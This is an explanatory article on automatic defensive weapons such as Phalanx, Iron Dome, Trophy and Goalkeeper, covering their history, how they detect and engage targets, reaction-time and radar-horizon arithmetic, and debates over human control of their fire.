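# Automatic defensive weapons: close-in guns, Iron Dome, tank protection and the limits of human control

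## What automatic defensive weapons are and where they came from

Automatic defensive weapons are guns, missile launchers and other devices that can detect an incoming missile, rocket or shell, calculate whether it threatens what they protect, and fire at it without a person approving the shot. Warships carry them, armies put them around towns and bases, and some tanks have them on the turret. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) traced them back to the Second World War in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They found that most of the weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves when the survey was written were defensive, and that militaries meant them to fire without human approval only when an attack left people too little time to respond.

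Some automatic defensive weapons fire without human approval, others launch nothing until an operator approves, and many can work either way, depending on a setting the crew chooses. A claim about human control, such as the one people often make that these weapons keep humans out of the loop, therefore means little unless it specifies the system and the setting.

### Guns, interceptors and tank protection

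A close-in weapon system (CIWS) is a short-range gun or missile mount that destroys missiles or aircraft that have passed the outer defences. The best-known example is the American Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20-millimetre cannon with its own mounted radars and computer. It protects little beyond the ship that carries it. A land version, C-RAM (for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), guards bases against shells and rockets. The naval version can also engage fast attack boats, but the land version engages only objects in the air. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

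Area defence systems protect a region, a city or a fleet. Israel's Iron Dome combines a radar, a control centre and launchers, and shoots down rockets with interceptors, the missiles that meet an incoming weapon in flight. A system that shoots only at rockets can mistakenly waste an interceptor or let a warhead through. The American Patriot and Aegis systems are also area defences, but they engage aircraft too, which makes their mistakes more serious because they can kill everyone on board.

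An active protection system (APS) uses sensors and countermeasures on a vehicle to defeat an incoming anti-tank rocket or missile before it hits. Israel's army used one, Trophy, on its Merkava tanks in the 2014 Gaza war.

Military writers distinguish hard kill, which physically destroys the incoming weapon, from soft kill, which confuses or jams it. An infrared jammer that breaks a guided missile's lock on a tank is one example of soft kill. Soft kill works only on guided weapons, so stopping an unguided rocket-propelled grenade requires hard kill. A hard-kill system on a tank doesn't have to destroy the missile completely, because its blast may knock the missile off its angle or set off the warhead too early. Hard kill also poses most of the danger to bystanders, because many of these systems fire explosive rounds close to the vehicle, where friendly infantry may be walking.

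The families can be used together. A warship may carry long-range missiles for the outer zone and Phalanx for whatever gets through. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes air defence systems in general as nodes in a wider network that shares data between radars. An operator may therefore be judging a target found by a radar elsewhere in the network.

### From first echo to kill assessment

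All of these weapons work through the same steps: detect, track, classify, prioritise, fire, assess.

A radar detects objects by sending out radio signals and picking up the echoes; some tank systems use infrared or ultraviolet sensors. The computer combines successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed and direction. It then classifies the object by comparing the track with criteria that people set beforehand. The most important criteria are trajectory and speed, so an object heading for the ship at the speed of a missile counts as a threat even if it is not a missile.

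Larger systems add further checks. Operators enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, and the system uses them to mark out zones where it is safe to attack. Many missile defences also have identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft answers. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft with a broken or switched-off transponder won't answer. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapons, and according to the naval reference site NavWeaps, Phalanx does not recognise IFF signals.

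When several objects meet the criteria, the computer ranks them. A close-in gun generally fires at the most imminent threat first, while Iron Dome's calculation depends mainly on where each rocket will land. The system then fires and assesses whether the target has disappeared or broken up, or whether it needs to fire again. The whole process for one target, from assigning a weapon to judging whether the target is destroyed, is called an engagement.

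Published accounts divide the sequence differently. Bode and Watts end theirs at the launch of the interceptor, while the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet also includes kill assessment among the functions that Phalanx performs by itself. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* page, separate systems usually handle search, threat evaluation, tracking, firing and the decision to cease fire. Phalanx combines them all in one mount. It comes up often in arguments about autonomous weapons because it can run an entire engagement and go on to the next one by itself.

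The classic systems do this with fixed rules. Engineers write the criteria, operators adjust some of the numbers, and in principle the same track gives the same result every time. These systems don't use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. Boulanin and Verbruggen called its use in weapons "still experimental" in 2017, because the behaviour of learning systems is hard to predict. Officials sometimes call the older technology AI, using the term much more broadly than is now usual. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that many weapons of fifteen or twenty years earlier already contained the artificial intelligence of their time.

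Simple rules work well against missiles because very little else in the sky near a warship flies straight at it at several hundred metres per second. Small, slow drones are harder targets. Bode and Watts cite media reports that Russian-made Pantsir systems in Libya struggled to intercept them and that drones destroyed some of the launchers. Some Ukrainian developers of vehicle protection have since turned to cameras and AI to catch small attack drones, so the established systems rely on fixed rules, but not everything now in development does. Militaries keep secret the exact parameters by which close-in weapons and tank systems rank their targets, so outsiders know more about the type of rule than its content.

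### What people decide, before the shot and during it

Three phrases describe a person's role when a weapon fires. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each engagement before the system fires. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system fires by itself and nobody can step in before the shot. The phrases fit a mode of operation better than a machine, because the same launcher may have a manual mode, in which a person approves every launch, and an automatic mode, in which it may fire at any target that meets its preset criteria.

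Boulanin and Verbruggen found both in-the-loop and on-the-loop modes in air defence. They assumed that close-in weapons normally run on the loop, because these are the last line of defence, and that the mode used for Iron Dome or Patriot depends on the threat and the circumstances. They acknowledged that they were making assumptions, because too little is public about the rules under which crews operate these systems to compare them in detail.

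Active protection systems are harder to label. Every model in SIPRI's data was designed to go from detection to firing without human involvement, because there is too little time for anyone to authorise the shot or even supervise it. The crew can switch the system off but cannot intervene between the detection of a rocket and the firing of the countermeasure. By the definitions above, each shot is out of the loop, although Boulanin and Verbruggen apply that label only to a South Korean sentry gun with a mode that needs no supervisor.

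Writers also use these terms differently. Bode and Watts, using a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, classify a weapon that selects a target and then waits for human approval as on the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen would call the same arrangement in the loop. Bode and Watts argue that when the system works at machine speed, having to approve can in practice mean only a brief chance to object. American policy long did not use the phrase "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision of that policy, corrected a four-star general who believed that the policy required a human in the decision. The revised text, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), has a category equivalent to on the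 loop, "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input to fire.

In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, replying for the Ministry of Defence, told the House of Lords that a few defensive systems such as Phalanx acquire their own targets, but that "a human is required to authorise weapons release". He did not say whether this meant that a person approves each burst, which would put a human in the loop, or that a person puts the gun into automatic mode, which would put a human on the loop at most.

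People exercise much of their control over these weapons before any target appears. Bode and Watts distinguish control through design, limits on use, and supervision during use. Design determines what types of target the weapon can engage. The crew largely sets the limits on use by deciding whether to switch the system on, which mode to choose, which zones to open or close, and what speeds to treat as threatening. For example, a Phalanx does not fire in standby but does in automatic mode with ammunition fed to the gun, and its operator can change the minimum and maximum target speeds by hand.

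These are real decisions, and a commander can make them calmly, but they cover a class of objects that nobody has yet seen. A crew that opens a zone to automatic fire relies on a forecast that no harmless object will fly through it in a way that matches the criteria, and the crew's control is only as good as that forecast.

Critics of autonomous weapons disagree about how much weight this earlier control deserves. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on such weapons, has accepted that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to stay within "meaningful human control", the contested standard for how much human understanding and judgement the use of a weapon requires. It reasoned that both systems operate within tight limits, aim at munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. Bode and Watts think this is too generous. They argue that the decisive part of control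 is what the operator understands and can question at the moment of use, and that good design or narrow limits cannot make up for its absence.

### From gun directors to Iron Dome

Boulanin and Verbruggen name the American Mark 56 gun director as the first automatic air defence system. A gun director tracks an aircraft and computes where to point the guns so that the shells hit it. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began work on the Mark 56 in 1943, after a success with the army. It had built a radar that could follow an aircraft automatically, and engineers had connected this to an electrical gun director from Bell Laboratories. In the summer of 1944, guns aimed by this combination defended England against the V-1 flying bomb, firing shells with fuzes that sensed when a target was near. The director computed its aim on the assumption that a target flew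 straight and level, and the pilotless V-1 did. Between 17 July and 31 August the guns brought down 1,286 V-1s, about a third of those launched in that period.

Ivan Getting, the physicist in charge of the Mark 56, argued in a letter to the navy in April 1945 that human judgement introduced wrong guesses. He wrote that operators succumbed to "battle fever", reacted slowly, and could not use all the data that radar supplied. Later arguments for automatic fire have mostly given similar reasons.

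His machine, the Mark 56, was nonetheless less automatic than its reputation. *Relative-Rate Antiaircraft Fire Control Systems*, a chapter of the US Navy manual *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, describes a system that produced accurate gun orders within two seconds of steady tracking but needed a crew of four to operate it. The crew found the target and pointed the director at it, and other sailors loaded the guns. The Mark 56, which did not reach the fleet until 1947, automated only the tracking and aiming.

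The push to automate the rest came from the anti-ship missile. On 21 October 1967 Egyptian missile boats fired Soviet-made Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* off Port Said. According to Time's *Middle East*, a news report from that year, sailors on deck saw a green flash and a white trail, tried to shoot the missile down with machine guns, and felt the ship turn sharply. The missile followed the turn and struck amidships. The attack killed 47 of the 199 men on board and wounded more than 100, according to the Center for Israel Education; Time's early figure was 49 dead. The *Eilat* sank during the ceasefire that followed the Six-Day War, which had ended in June. NavWeaps and Bode and Watts both mistakenly place the sinking in the war itself.

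Until then, according to NavWeaps, fleets had prepared mainly for piloted aircraft. Now a small navy with a few fast boats could sink a destroyer. The US Navy had begun testing a short-range missile defence in February 1967, eight months before the sinking, but the loss made such work more urgent. General Dynamics built the Phalanx, an automated naval version of an army anti-aircraft gun. A prototype went to sea in 1973, production began in 1978, and the aircraft carrier USS *Coral Sea* received the first operational system in 1980.

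Soviet engineers were meanwhile applying the idea to tanks. Research on active protection goes back to the 1950s, and the oldest model in SIPRI's data dates from 1978. The Soviet Drozd, the first system to become operational, covered only a 60-degree arc in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret towards the danger. Cheap weapons also drove this work. Boulanin and Verbruggen link the revival of interest in the years before 2017 to the spread of guided anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled grenades among armed groups. Israel put Iron Dome into service in 2011 to counter another cheap weapon, the short-range rockets that militants fire at towns.

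In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, 63 of them with more than one type. Active protection was much rarer. They found 17 hard-kill models, of which seven were in use, three were under development, six had never found a buyer or user and one was retired. Bode and Watts still relied on the figure of 89 in 2021. Their own catalogue lists 28 air defence systems held by at least 60 states, but it is a selection, not a new count. The tank figures have certainly changed, because Turkey and Ukraine, which were not among SIPRI's nine producers of active protection systems, have since developed their own. The figure of 89 includes systems that SIPRI classed as semi-automatic. It measures ownership and doesn't show how many of those countries let the weapons fire without approval, or how often.

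## Why there is too little time for a human decision

The usual argument for automatic fire is that a person would have too little time to decide. The time available is the distance at which a defender can first detect an incoming weapon, divided by the weapon's speed, minus the time that the radar, computer and gun need. A tank crew under fire at close range has no time to decide. A warship's crew may have most of a minute or almost no time, depending on the missile.

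### The horizon at sea

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies just above the waves. The missile comes into view at a distance of roughly

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the antenna in metres and h₂ is the height of the missile in metres. The formula comes from Pythagoras's theorem. A line of sight from height h grazes the surface at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius, and a second stretch of the same kind runs from that point up to the missile. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which lets them reach a little beyond the geometric horizon. Engineers allow for this by using a radius of about 8,500 kilometres in place of the true 6,400, and that produces the factor 4.12.

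A radar antenna at a height of 20 metres can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second, two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes just over 32 seconds.

A crew will often have less time than this. Waves also reflect radar, so a small missile can stay hidden among their echoes for some kilometres after it clears the horizon. A missile fired from a nearby coast or a small boat may start inside the horizon. Much of the remaining time then passes before the missile comes within the gun's short range. According to NavWeaps, Phalanx detects a target at 10 nautical miles, locks on at 5 and opens fire at about 2, and one of its standard rounds has a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres.

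| Distance from the ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 27.6 km (radar horizon in the example) | 92 s | 32 s |
| 18.5 km (10 nautical miles, detection) | 62 s | 22 s |
| 9.3 km (5 nautical miles, lock-on) | 31 s | 11 s |
| 3.7 km (2 nautical miles, opening fire) | 12 s | 4 s |
| 1.5 km (maximum effective range of the round) | 5 s | 2 s |

The slower missile flies for about 49 seconds between detection and opening fire, and the faster one for about 17. In 49 seconds, an alert operator could study a single track and approve or refuse the shot, so human approval may sometimes be possible at sea. But it is useless once the gun is firing. If the first burst misses, or a second missile appears close behind the first, noticing the problem, judging it, aiming and hitting must all happen in the remaining 12 seconds for the slower missile or 4 for the faster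 one.

Sailors run short of time to work out what an object is and whether to shoot at it, which takes much longer than a reflex. In the US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, Kunstmann (2025) describes these weapons as "created for automated responses that exceed human reaction times". That wording is loose, because twelve seconds is about fifty times as long as a person needs to press a button when a light comes on.

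Attackers deliberately reduce the time defenders have. The textbook *Missile Defense Problem*, by Boord and Hoffman, counts this among the most effective ways to get through a defence. In the example above, a missile flying at a height of 2 metres instead of 5 takes 11 seconds off the defender's 92. Flying at 850 metres per second instead of 300 takes off 60.

### A grenade fired from 50 metres

A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from across a street may have 50 metres to travel. At 300 metres per second, roughly the top speed of the common RPG-7, it arrives in 0.17 seconds. Below the Turret Ring's *Hardkill APS overview* (2017), a defence blogger's survey of tank protection, puts the RPG-7's top speed at 294 metres per second.

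Psychologists measure the fastest human responses by asking people to press a button as soon as a signal appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand and found an average of 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting delays in the screen and the mouse. The youngest group, aged 18 to 24, averaged 200 after the same correction. The researchers also measured how long each person took to move a finger, and from this they estimated that detecting the signal alone takes 131 milliseconds, during which the grenade covers 39 of its 50 metres.

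Choosing between responses takes longer. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) describes an experiment in which people rested four fingers on four buttons and pressed the one that matched a digit on a screen. Those aged about 30 took 539 milliseconds on average, compared with 290 when there was one signal and one button. At 50, the averages were 623 and 318. The grenade would fly 162 metres in 539 milliseconds.

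The two studies disagree about the simple test, and Woods and colleagues suspect that much of the variation between laboratories comes from equipment. The disagreement hardly matters for a tank crew, because both tests are far easier than the real task. The volunteers had practised, their fingers were already on the buttons, and they knew that a signal would come within a few seconds. A tank commander would have to notice a grenade that could come from any side, recognise it and choose to fire. Young, trained soldiers may be quicker than the average adult, but Der and Deary found few people who averaged much below 200 milliseconds even on the simple test.

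A grenade speeds up after it leaves its launcher. Even if it averaged only 150 metres per second over the 50 metres, it would arrive in 0.33 seconds. A person could react by reflex in that time but could not choose among four options, and the countermeasure would have almost no time to work after someone pressed the button.

Some machines are too slow as well. Below the Turret Ring gives a rule for the shortest range at which an active protection system can stop a weapon:

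minimum distance = interception distance + (reaction time × speed of the weapon)

The interception distance is how far from the vehicle the countermeasure meets the weapon. The reaction time covers everything the system does from detection onwards. The blog reports that German army experts estimated Trophy's reaction time at 300 to 350 milliseconds. Trophy meets its targets 10 to 30 metres from the vehicle, so for a grenade travelling at 294 metres per second, the rule gives a minimum of roughly 100 to 130 metres. If those estimates are right, Trophy cannot stop such a grenade fired from across the street. But the estimates come from outsiders, and Boulanin and Verbruggen also had trouble finding reliable reaction times for individual systems.

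One system, the Active Defence System (AMAP-ADS) from the German firm Rheinmetall, has a published reaction time below one millisecond. It has sensors and countermeasures all around the vehicle, so it doesn't have to turn a launcher towards the threat. Army Technology's *Rheinmetall, ADS conduct AMAP-ADS live fire testing* reports a trial in which the system destroyed an RPG-7 fired from 18 metres away. At full speed a grenade covers that distance in 0.06 seconds, less than half the time a person needs to detect a signal.

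### Where the 400-metre figure comes from

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away. But a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers only 90 metres in that time, so the 400 metres must account for more than reaction time.

They took it from a 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*. A note under a diagram in the briefing quotes it from a Congressional Budget Office working paper, *Technical Challenges of the U.S. Army's Ground Combat Vehicle Program* (Kempinski and Murphy, 2012). The working paper credits its diagram partly to an article by two German authors, Haug and Wagner, and the web address it gives for the article is on a site about AMAP-ADS. The comparison favours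 AMAP-ADS, because the paper contrasts the 300-millisecond system with one that reacts in half a millisecond and can stop missiles launched from within 10 metres. The paper calls the second system "nearly 100 times faster", although 300 divided by 0.5 is 600.

None of the three reports gives the missile's speed. The rule from Below the Turret Ring adds 10 to 30 metres for the interception distance, which brings the total for a 300 m/s missile to between 100 and 120 metres. That leaves about 280 metres unexplained.

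One possible explanation for the 400 metres is that the 300 milliseconds began only after the system had spent about 0.9 seconds detecting and tracking the missile. Kempinski and Murphy point out that a system may need time to pick a round out of the background clutter, and must then track it to see whether it will hit the vehicle. The other possibility is a much faster missile, flying at about 1,200 to 1,300 metres per second.

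The working paper suggests that speed is the explanation. It says the same 300-millisecond system can stop an RPG-7 only if the grenade is fired from at least 30 to 100 metres away, depending on its speed. At 294 metres per second, with interception 10 metres from the vehicle, the rule gives 98 metres, close to the top of that range. An extra 0.9 seconds would have raised the minimum distance above 350 metres. A second blog, Defense and Freedom's *Active Protection Suites (for AFV)* (2009), also supports this. It summarises a German article by Haug, probably an earlier version of the one behind the diagram, and says that systems in the millisecond class need long minimum distances against tank shells and "high velocity" missiles.

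The 400-metre figure therefore most likely describes a weapon about as fast as a tank shell, so it is not "typical". The missiles that most armies and armed groups fire at tanks fly at a few hundred metres per second, for which 100 to 120 metres is a better estimate. Boulanin and Verbruggen also left out the shorter distances for the RPG-7, which the congressional briefing had kept, so a reader of their survey could easily think that a 300-millisecond system is useless against anything fired from closer than 400 metres.

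Correcting the figure matters at long range, but it does not give the crew any more time at close range, where a missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses 120 metres in 0.4 seconds. The congressional briefing gives the Russian Konkurs missile a range of 4 kilometres, which takes 13 seconds to cover at the same speed. Boulanin and Verbruggen's point that tank protection leaves no time for human approval or supervision is plainly true of grenades and short-range missiles. For a missile fired from 4 kilometres away, it holds only if the vehicle's sensors detect the missile late, or if the designers want a single procedure that also works against a grenade fired from across the street.

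### Several targets at once

A crew with enough time to decide on one missile may not have enough for six. If each decision takes a fixed time, the number a person can make is the time available divided by the time per decision.

Suppose an operator takes 10 seconds per target, and six missiles appear together at 10 nautical miles, flying at 300 metres per second. The operator can finish four decisions in the 49 seconds before the missiles come within gun range. The operator finishes the fifth when the missiles are 12 seconds from the ship, and the sixth when they are less than 2 seconds away. If the missiles fly at 850 metres per second, the operator finishes one decision before the gun should open fire and a second just before impact, with no time for the other four. An operator taking 5 seconds per target could handle all six slower missiles in time, but only three of the fast ones.

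Ten seconds is an assumption, and a navy could reduce the total time in other ways. Two operators could divide the targets, although they would need to agree quickly on who takes which. An officer could also approve all six at once. That saves the most time but gives up the individual check, which matters if one of the six tracks is a friendly aircraft. Automatic mode extends group approval to targets that have not yet appeared.

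Automatic systems can also run out of time. Phalanx can process six threats at once but shoots at them one after another. If it needed three seconds for each, it could deal with four of the slower missiles in the last 12 seconds, or one of the faster missiles in the last 4. Trophy's launchers each hold one ready round, and Below the Turret Ring estimates from the maker's video that they take more than 1.5 seconds to reload. A grenade flies about 440 metres in that time, so two grenades fired together from a shorter distance at the same side of the tank would probably defeat the system.

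Attackers already use volleys. Chechen fighters in Grozny fired grenades in groups to get through the explosive armour on Russian tanks, and Kempinski and Murphy warn that the same tactic could work against active protection. American tests provide little evidence of how well it would work. Of the 147 firings planned in one programme they describe, only 19 per cent involved two grenades at once, and more than a third of the 147 never took place. Larger defences have the same weakness. British Pugwash (2021), part of an international movement of scientists concerned with arms control, judged that theatre missile defence is reasonably capable in some conditions but that its performance depends heavily on how many missiles are fired together.

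Large attacks are a good reason to automate, because a computer can rank six tracks long before a person has looked at the second. Automation may still not be enough against attacks of that size.

### Decisions that the arithmetic leaves open

These calculations apply only to decisions made after a weapon is in the air, so they do not limit earlier choices about activation, zones and modes. But those choices can reduce protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that soldiers may have to switch active protection off when infantry are close to the vehicle or civilians are nearby. These are often places where someone can fire a grenade from across the street.

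A person can also approve a particular target early and leave the moment of firing to the machine. An operator who sees a subsonic missile at 18 kilometres has time to approve it as a target, and the gun can then wait until the missile is close enough. A human still decides whether to engage the target, although nobody approves the individual bursts. A missile that first appears at 4 kilometres leaves too little time for this.

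The case for automatic fire is much weaker for long-range defence against aircraft. For an aircraft at 10,000 metres and the same ship's antenna at 20 metres, the horizon formula gives about 430 kilometres, which takes nearly half an hour to fly at 250 metres per second. The power of the radar will usually limit the warning time before the horizon does. Ballistic missiles come much faster, and the short-range rockets that Iron Dome faces leave its crews far less than half an hour. But a crew that lets a long-range system fire by itself at aircraft needs a reason besides the horizon, such as a mass attack or an aircraft that appears suddenly at close range.

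Earlier detection can also give defenders more time at sea. A taller mast adds little because the formula uses square roots: raising the antenna from 20 to 40 metres gives 25 more seconds against the slower missile and 9 against the faster. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 235 kilometres away, which is 13 minutes of warning at 300 metres per second and more than four and a half at 850. But the fleet has to keep the aircraft in the air and a data link working, and the radar has to pick out a small missile against the sea below. The extra minutes also come before the missile reaches the gun's range. They give people longer to identify the target and let the fleet engage it sooner with longer-range missiles, but the missile still covers the last 2 nautical miles in 12 seconds at the slower speed and 4 at the faster.

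When a grenade is fired at a tank from 50 metres away, earlier detection would mean finding the person with the launcher before the shot. Kempinski and Murphy report that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, dressed as civilians and carrying hand-held anti-tank weapons, often escaped long-range detection and attacked coalition vehicles.

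## How Phalanx and similar ship guns find and shoot at a missile

To start a Phalanx engagement, an operator has to switch the gun to automatic at a control panel in the ship's combat information centre, the room where the crew follows the battle on screens. The crew of the frigate USS *Stark* had left their Phalanx in standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987. In automatic mode, Phalanx needs little from the ship beyond electrical power, cooling water and the ship's heading.

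### From first contact to first shot

Phalanx has two radars, and the upper one searches for targets. In the original version, according to NavWeaps, it turns 90 times a minute, so it scans each direction every two-thirds of a second. It detects a missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres), and the computer starts a track. A missile flying at 300 metres per second moves 200 metres between sweeps, so the radar scans it about 46 times before it reaches 5 nautical miles, compared with 16 times for a missile flying at 850 metres per second.

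The lower radar locks on to the missile at about 5 nautical miles. It measures the missile's speed from the change in the echo's frequency, and its direction by comparing the echo of a single pulse across several overlapping beams. These measurements are precise enough to aim a gun, but the radar covers only a small patch of sky at a time.

The gun opens fire at about 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres). The standard round's maximum effective range is less than half that, at 1,490 metres, but the missile keeps approaching while the bullets are in the air. A bullet leaves the barrel at 1,113 metres per second and, ignoring air resistance, takes 1.3 seconds to cover 1,490 metres. To hit at that distance, the gun must fire when a 300 m/s missile is still 1,900 metres away, or when an 850 m/s missile is 2,600 metres away. Air resistance slows the bullet, so the gun has to fire somewhat earlier.

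Opening fire at 2 nautical miles therefore makes sense against a fast missile but is early against a slow one. According to NavWeaps, the software may set a different range. Some descriptions of Phalanx give about 1 nautical mile, which would suit the slower target. All these figures are approximate, and the Federation of American Scientists' reference page, *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, lists the gun's range as classified.

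### Three tests for a target

While the track builds up, the computer applies three tests to it:

1. Is the object getting closer to the ship?
2. Could it hit the ship, given its heading and speed, if it manoeuvred?
3. Is its speed between the minimum and the maximum that the gun will engage?

An anti-ship missile flying toward the ship at 300 metres per second passes all three tests. A bomber that has just attacked and is flying away fails the first, so the gun does not fire at it.

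A slow airliner is a harder case. Suppose one is coming in to land at a coastal airport at 70 metres per second, with the ship roughly ahead of it. It passes the first test because the distance is shrinking, and the second because it could turn and hit the ship. Only the minimum speed keeps the gun from treating it as a target. The gun would ignore the airliner if the minimum were 100 metres per second, but would treat it as a target if the minimum were 60. (Both minimums are invented, because the real limits are secret.) At cruising height an airliner flies at about 250 metres per second, close to the speed of a slow missile, but it is about 10 kilometres up, far out of the gun's reach.

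The operator's ability to change the speed limits matters more now that cheap drones attack ships. Many propeller-driven attack drones fly at around 50 metres per second, slower than an airliner on its approach, so a minimum speed low enough to let the gun fire at these drones cannot also rule out the airliner. An operator who lowers the limit to catch drones has to protect harmless aircraft in some other way.

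Phalanx has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which would help it recognize friendly military aircraft. It treats a helicopter returning to its own ship like any other approaching object, so the crew must keep the helicopter out of the gun's way or take the gun out of automatic mode. The current version, Block 1B, entered service around 2000 and has an infrared camera. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the camera as a means of engaging helicopters and other slow targets. It also gives the operator an image to help judge what the target is.

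In automatic mode a person is on the loop, since the system has a manual override, according to FAS. In another setting the computer only recommends firing and the operator gives the order, which puts a person in the loop. Mistakes can still happen, as in 1996, when the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American aircraft while under manual control.

### Following its own bullets

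Phalanx measures how far its bullets miss and corrects its aim as it fires, a method engineers call closed-loop spotting. Its radar tracks both the outgoing bullets and the incoming missile, the computer compares the two paths, and motors shift the gun until the stream of bullets meets the target. With older gun directors such as the Mark 56, if the sights were slightly out of line or the wind was stronger than expected, shells kept missing in the same direction until somebody noticed and corrected the aim.

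According to NavWeaps, the third bullet out of the barrel is usually on target. If so, the gun was aimed well from the start, because the radar could hardly have tracked the first bullet and corrected the aim in time. At 75 rounds a second, the third bullet leaves 0.027 seconds after the first, which has flown only 30 metres by then. The radar may detect an error early in the bullets' flight, but if the aim is corrected only after the first bullet passes a missile 1,490 metres away, the gun has already fired another 100 rounds.

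Closed-loop spotting removes errors that stay the same from one bullet to the next, but not random scatter, which the makers reduced in Block 1B with longer, thicker barrels and a brace to hold them steady. It also cannot correct a bullet in flight. A missile that turns at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity, moves more than 40 metres sideways in the 1.3 seconds a bullet takes to reach it. The gun then depends on its software to predict the turn, and Block 1A introduced a new computer for manoeuvring targets.

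The standard naval round is a tungsten dart about 13 millimetres thick, inside a plastic sleeve that drops off after firing. Until 1988 the US Navy used depleted uranium instead of tungsten. The round contains no explosive, but the dart can set off the missile's warhead or tear holes in the body so that the rush of air breaks the missile apart.

The computer counts a target as killed when it disappears from the radar, or when its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. NavWeaps calls the second case a "soft kill", but in usual military usage both are hard kills. Once the computer registers a kill, the gun moves on to the next target or stops firing, and the radar keeps searching.

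These rules are based on the target's movement, which can be a misleading sign of damage. A missile with a wrecked guidance system may fly on in a straight line and still look like a threat. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx hit a drone and then fired at it again as it fell into the sea, and some of the bullets struck another ship. The gun may also destroy a missile too late. If a missile breaks up 500 metres away while travelling at 300 metres per second, the pieces can reach the ship in less than two seconds.

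### Twenty seconds of ammunition

The first production version, Block 0, carried 989 rounds and fired 3,000 a minute, or 50 a second, so it could fire for just under 20 seconds. Block 1, from 1988, carried 1,550 rounds, enough for 31 seconds at the same rate. A faster gun drive then raised the rate to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, which cut the firing time to about 21 seconds. The larger magazine therefore let the navy fire more rounds at each missile, with almost no gain in total firing time.

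A gun firing continuously at a 300 m/s missile over its last 2 nautical miles would use about 900 rounds in 12 seconds, well over half the magazine. Against an 850 m/s missile, it would use about 330. The gun can also fire bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, and a full magazine holds enough for 15 bursts of 100. According to NavWeaps, the software from Block 1 onwards matches burst length to the type of target to save ammunition.

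Two sailors needed 10 to 30 minutes to reload the Block 0 Phalanx. Later versions take less than five minutes, but a missile travelling at 300 metres per second flies up to 90 kilometres in that time, so in practice crews reload between attacks.

### Goalkeeper, the Chinese guns and SeaRAM

Other navies use guns of similar design. The Dutch Goalkeeper, which dates from 1979, uses the seven-barrelled 30-millimetre cannon of the American A-10 attack aircraft. China's Type 730 also has seven 30-millimetre barrels, and its successor, the Type 1130, has eleven. The American SeaRAM keeps the sensors of Phalanx but replaces the gun with a launcher for small guided missiles.

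| System | Rounds per minute | Full magazine lasts | Published effective range | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx Block 1B | 4,500 | 21 s | 1,490 m | On the loop in automatic; in the loop if the operator orders each shot |
| Goalkeeper | 4,200 | 17 s | 1,500 to 2,000 m | On the loop once the crew has activated it |
| Type 730 | 5,800 | 13 s | up to 3,000 m | Automatic, with human oversight |
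| Type 1130 | 10,000 or more | 8 or 15 s (accounts of the magazine differ) | 3,000 to 4,000 m | Automatic, with human oversight |
| SeaRAM | fires missiles | does not apply | beyond the range of the gun | Probably as for Phalanx |

Much of the apparent Chinese lead in range may come from a looser definition of "effective". Published figures for a later version of the Type 730 give an effective range of 2,500 metres against missiles but an "interception" range of only 1,400. Some comparisons give Goalkeeper a range of 3,500 metres, about twice the figure in the table. The Type 730 should still have some advantage over Phalanx, because a 30-millimetre round is heavier than a 20-millimetre one, so it keeps its speed for longer and does more damage.

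Goalkeeper engages a missile too quickly for a supervisor to do much. Against a missile at twice the speed of sound, it reportedly needs 5.5 seconds from detection to kill. It opens fire when the missile is 1,500 metres away and finishes at 300 metres, firing about 120 rounds in less than two seconds. That leaves under four seconds to detect the missile, classify it and turn the gun. An operator who was already watching could press a stop button in that time, but could hardly work out whether to press it. Goalkeeper does have IFF, which removes one source of error that a Phalanx crew has to handle.

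"Human oversight" of the Chinese guns could mean that an operator approves each engagement or only that someone can switch the gun off. Chinese television has credited the Type 1130 with stopping 96 per cent of missiles flying at up to four times the speed of sound. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of firings and how the targets flew.

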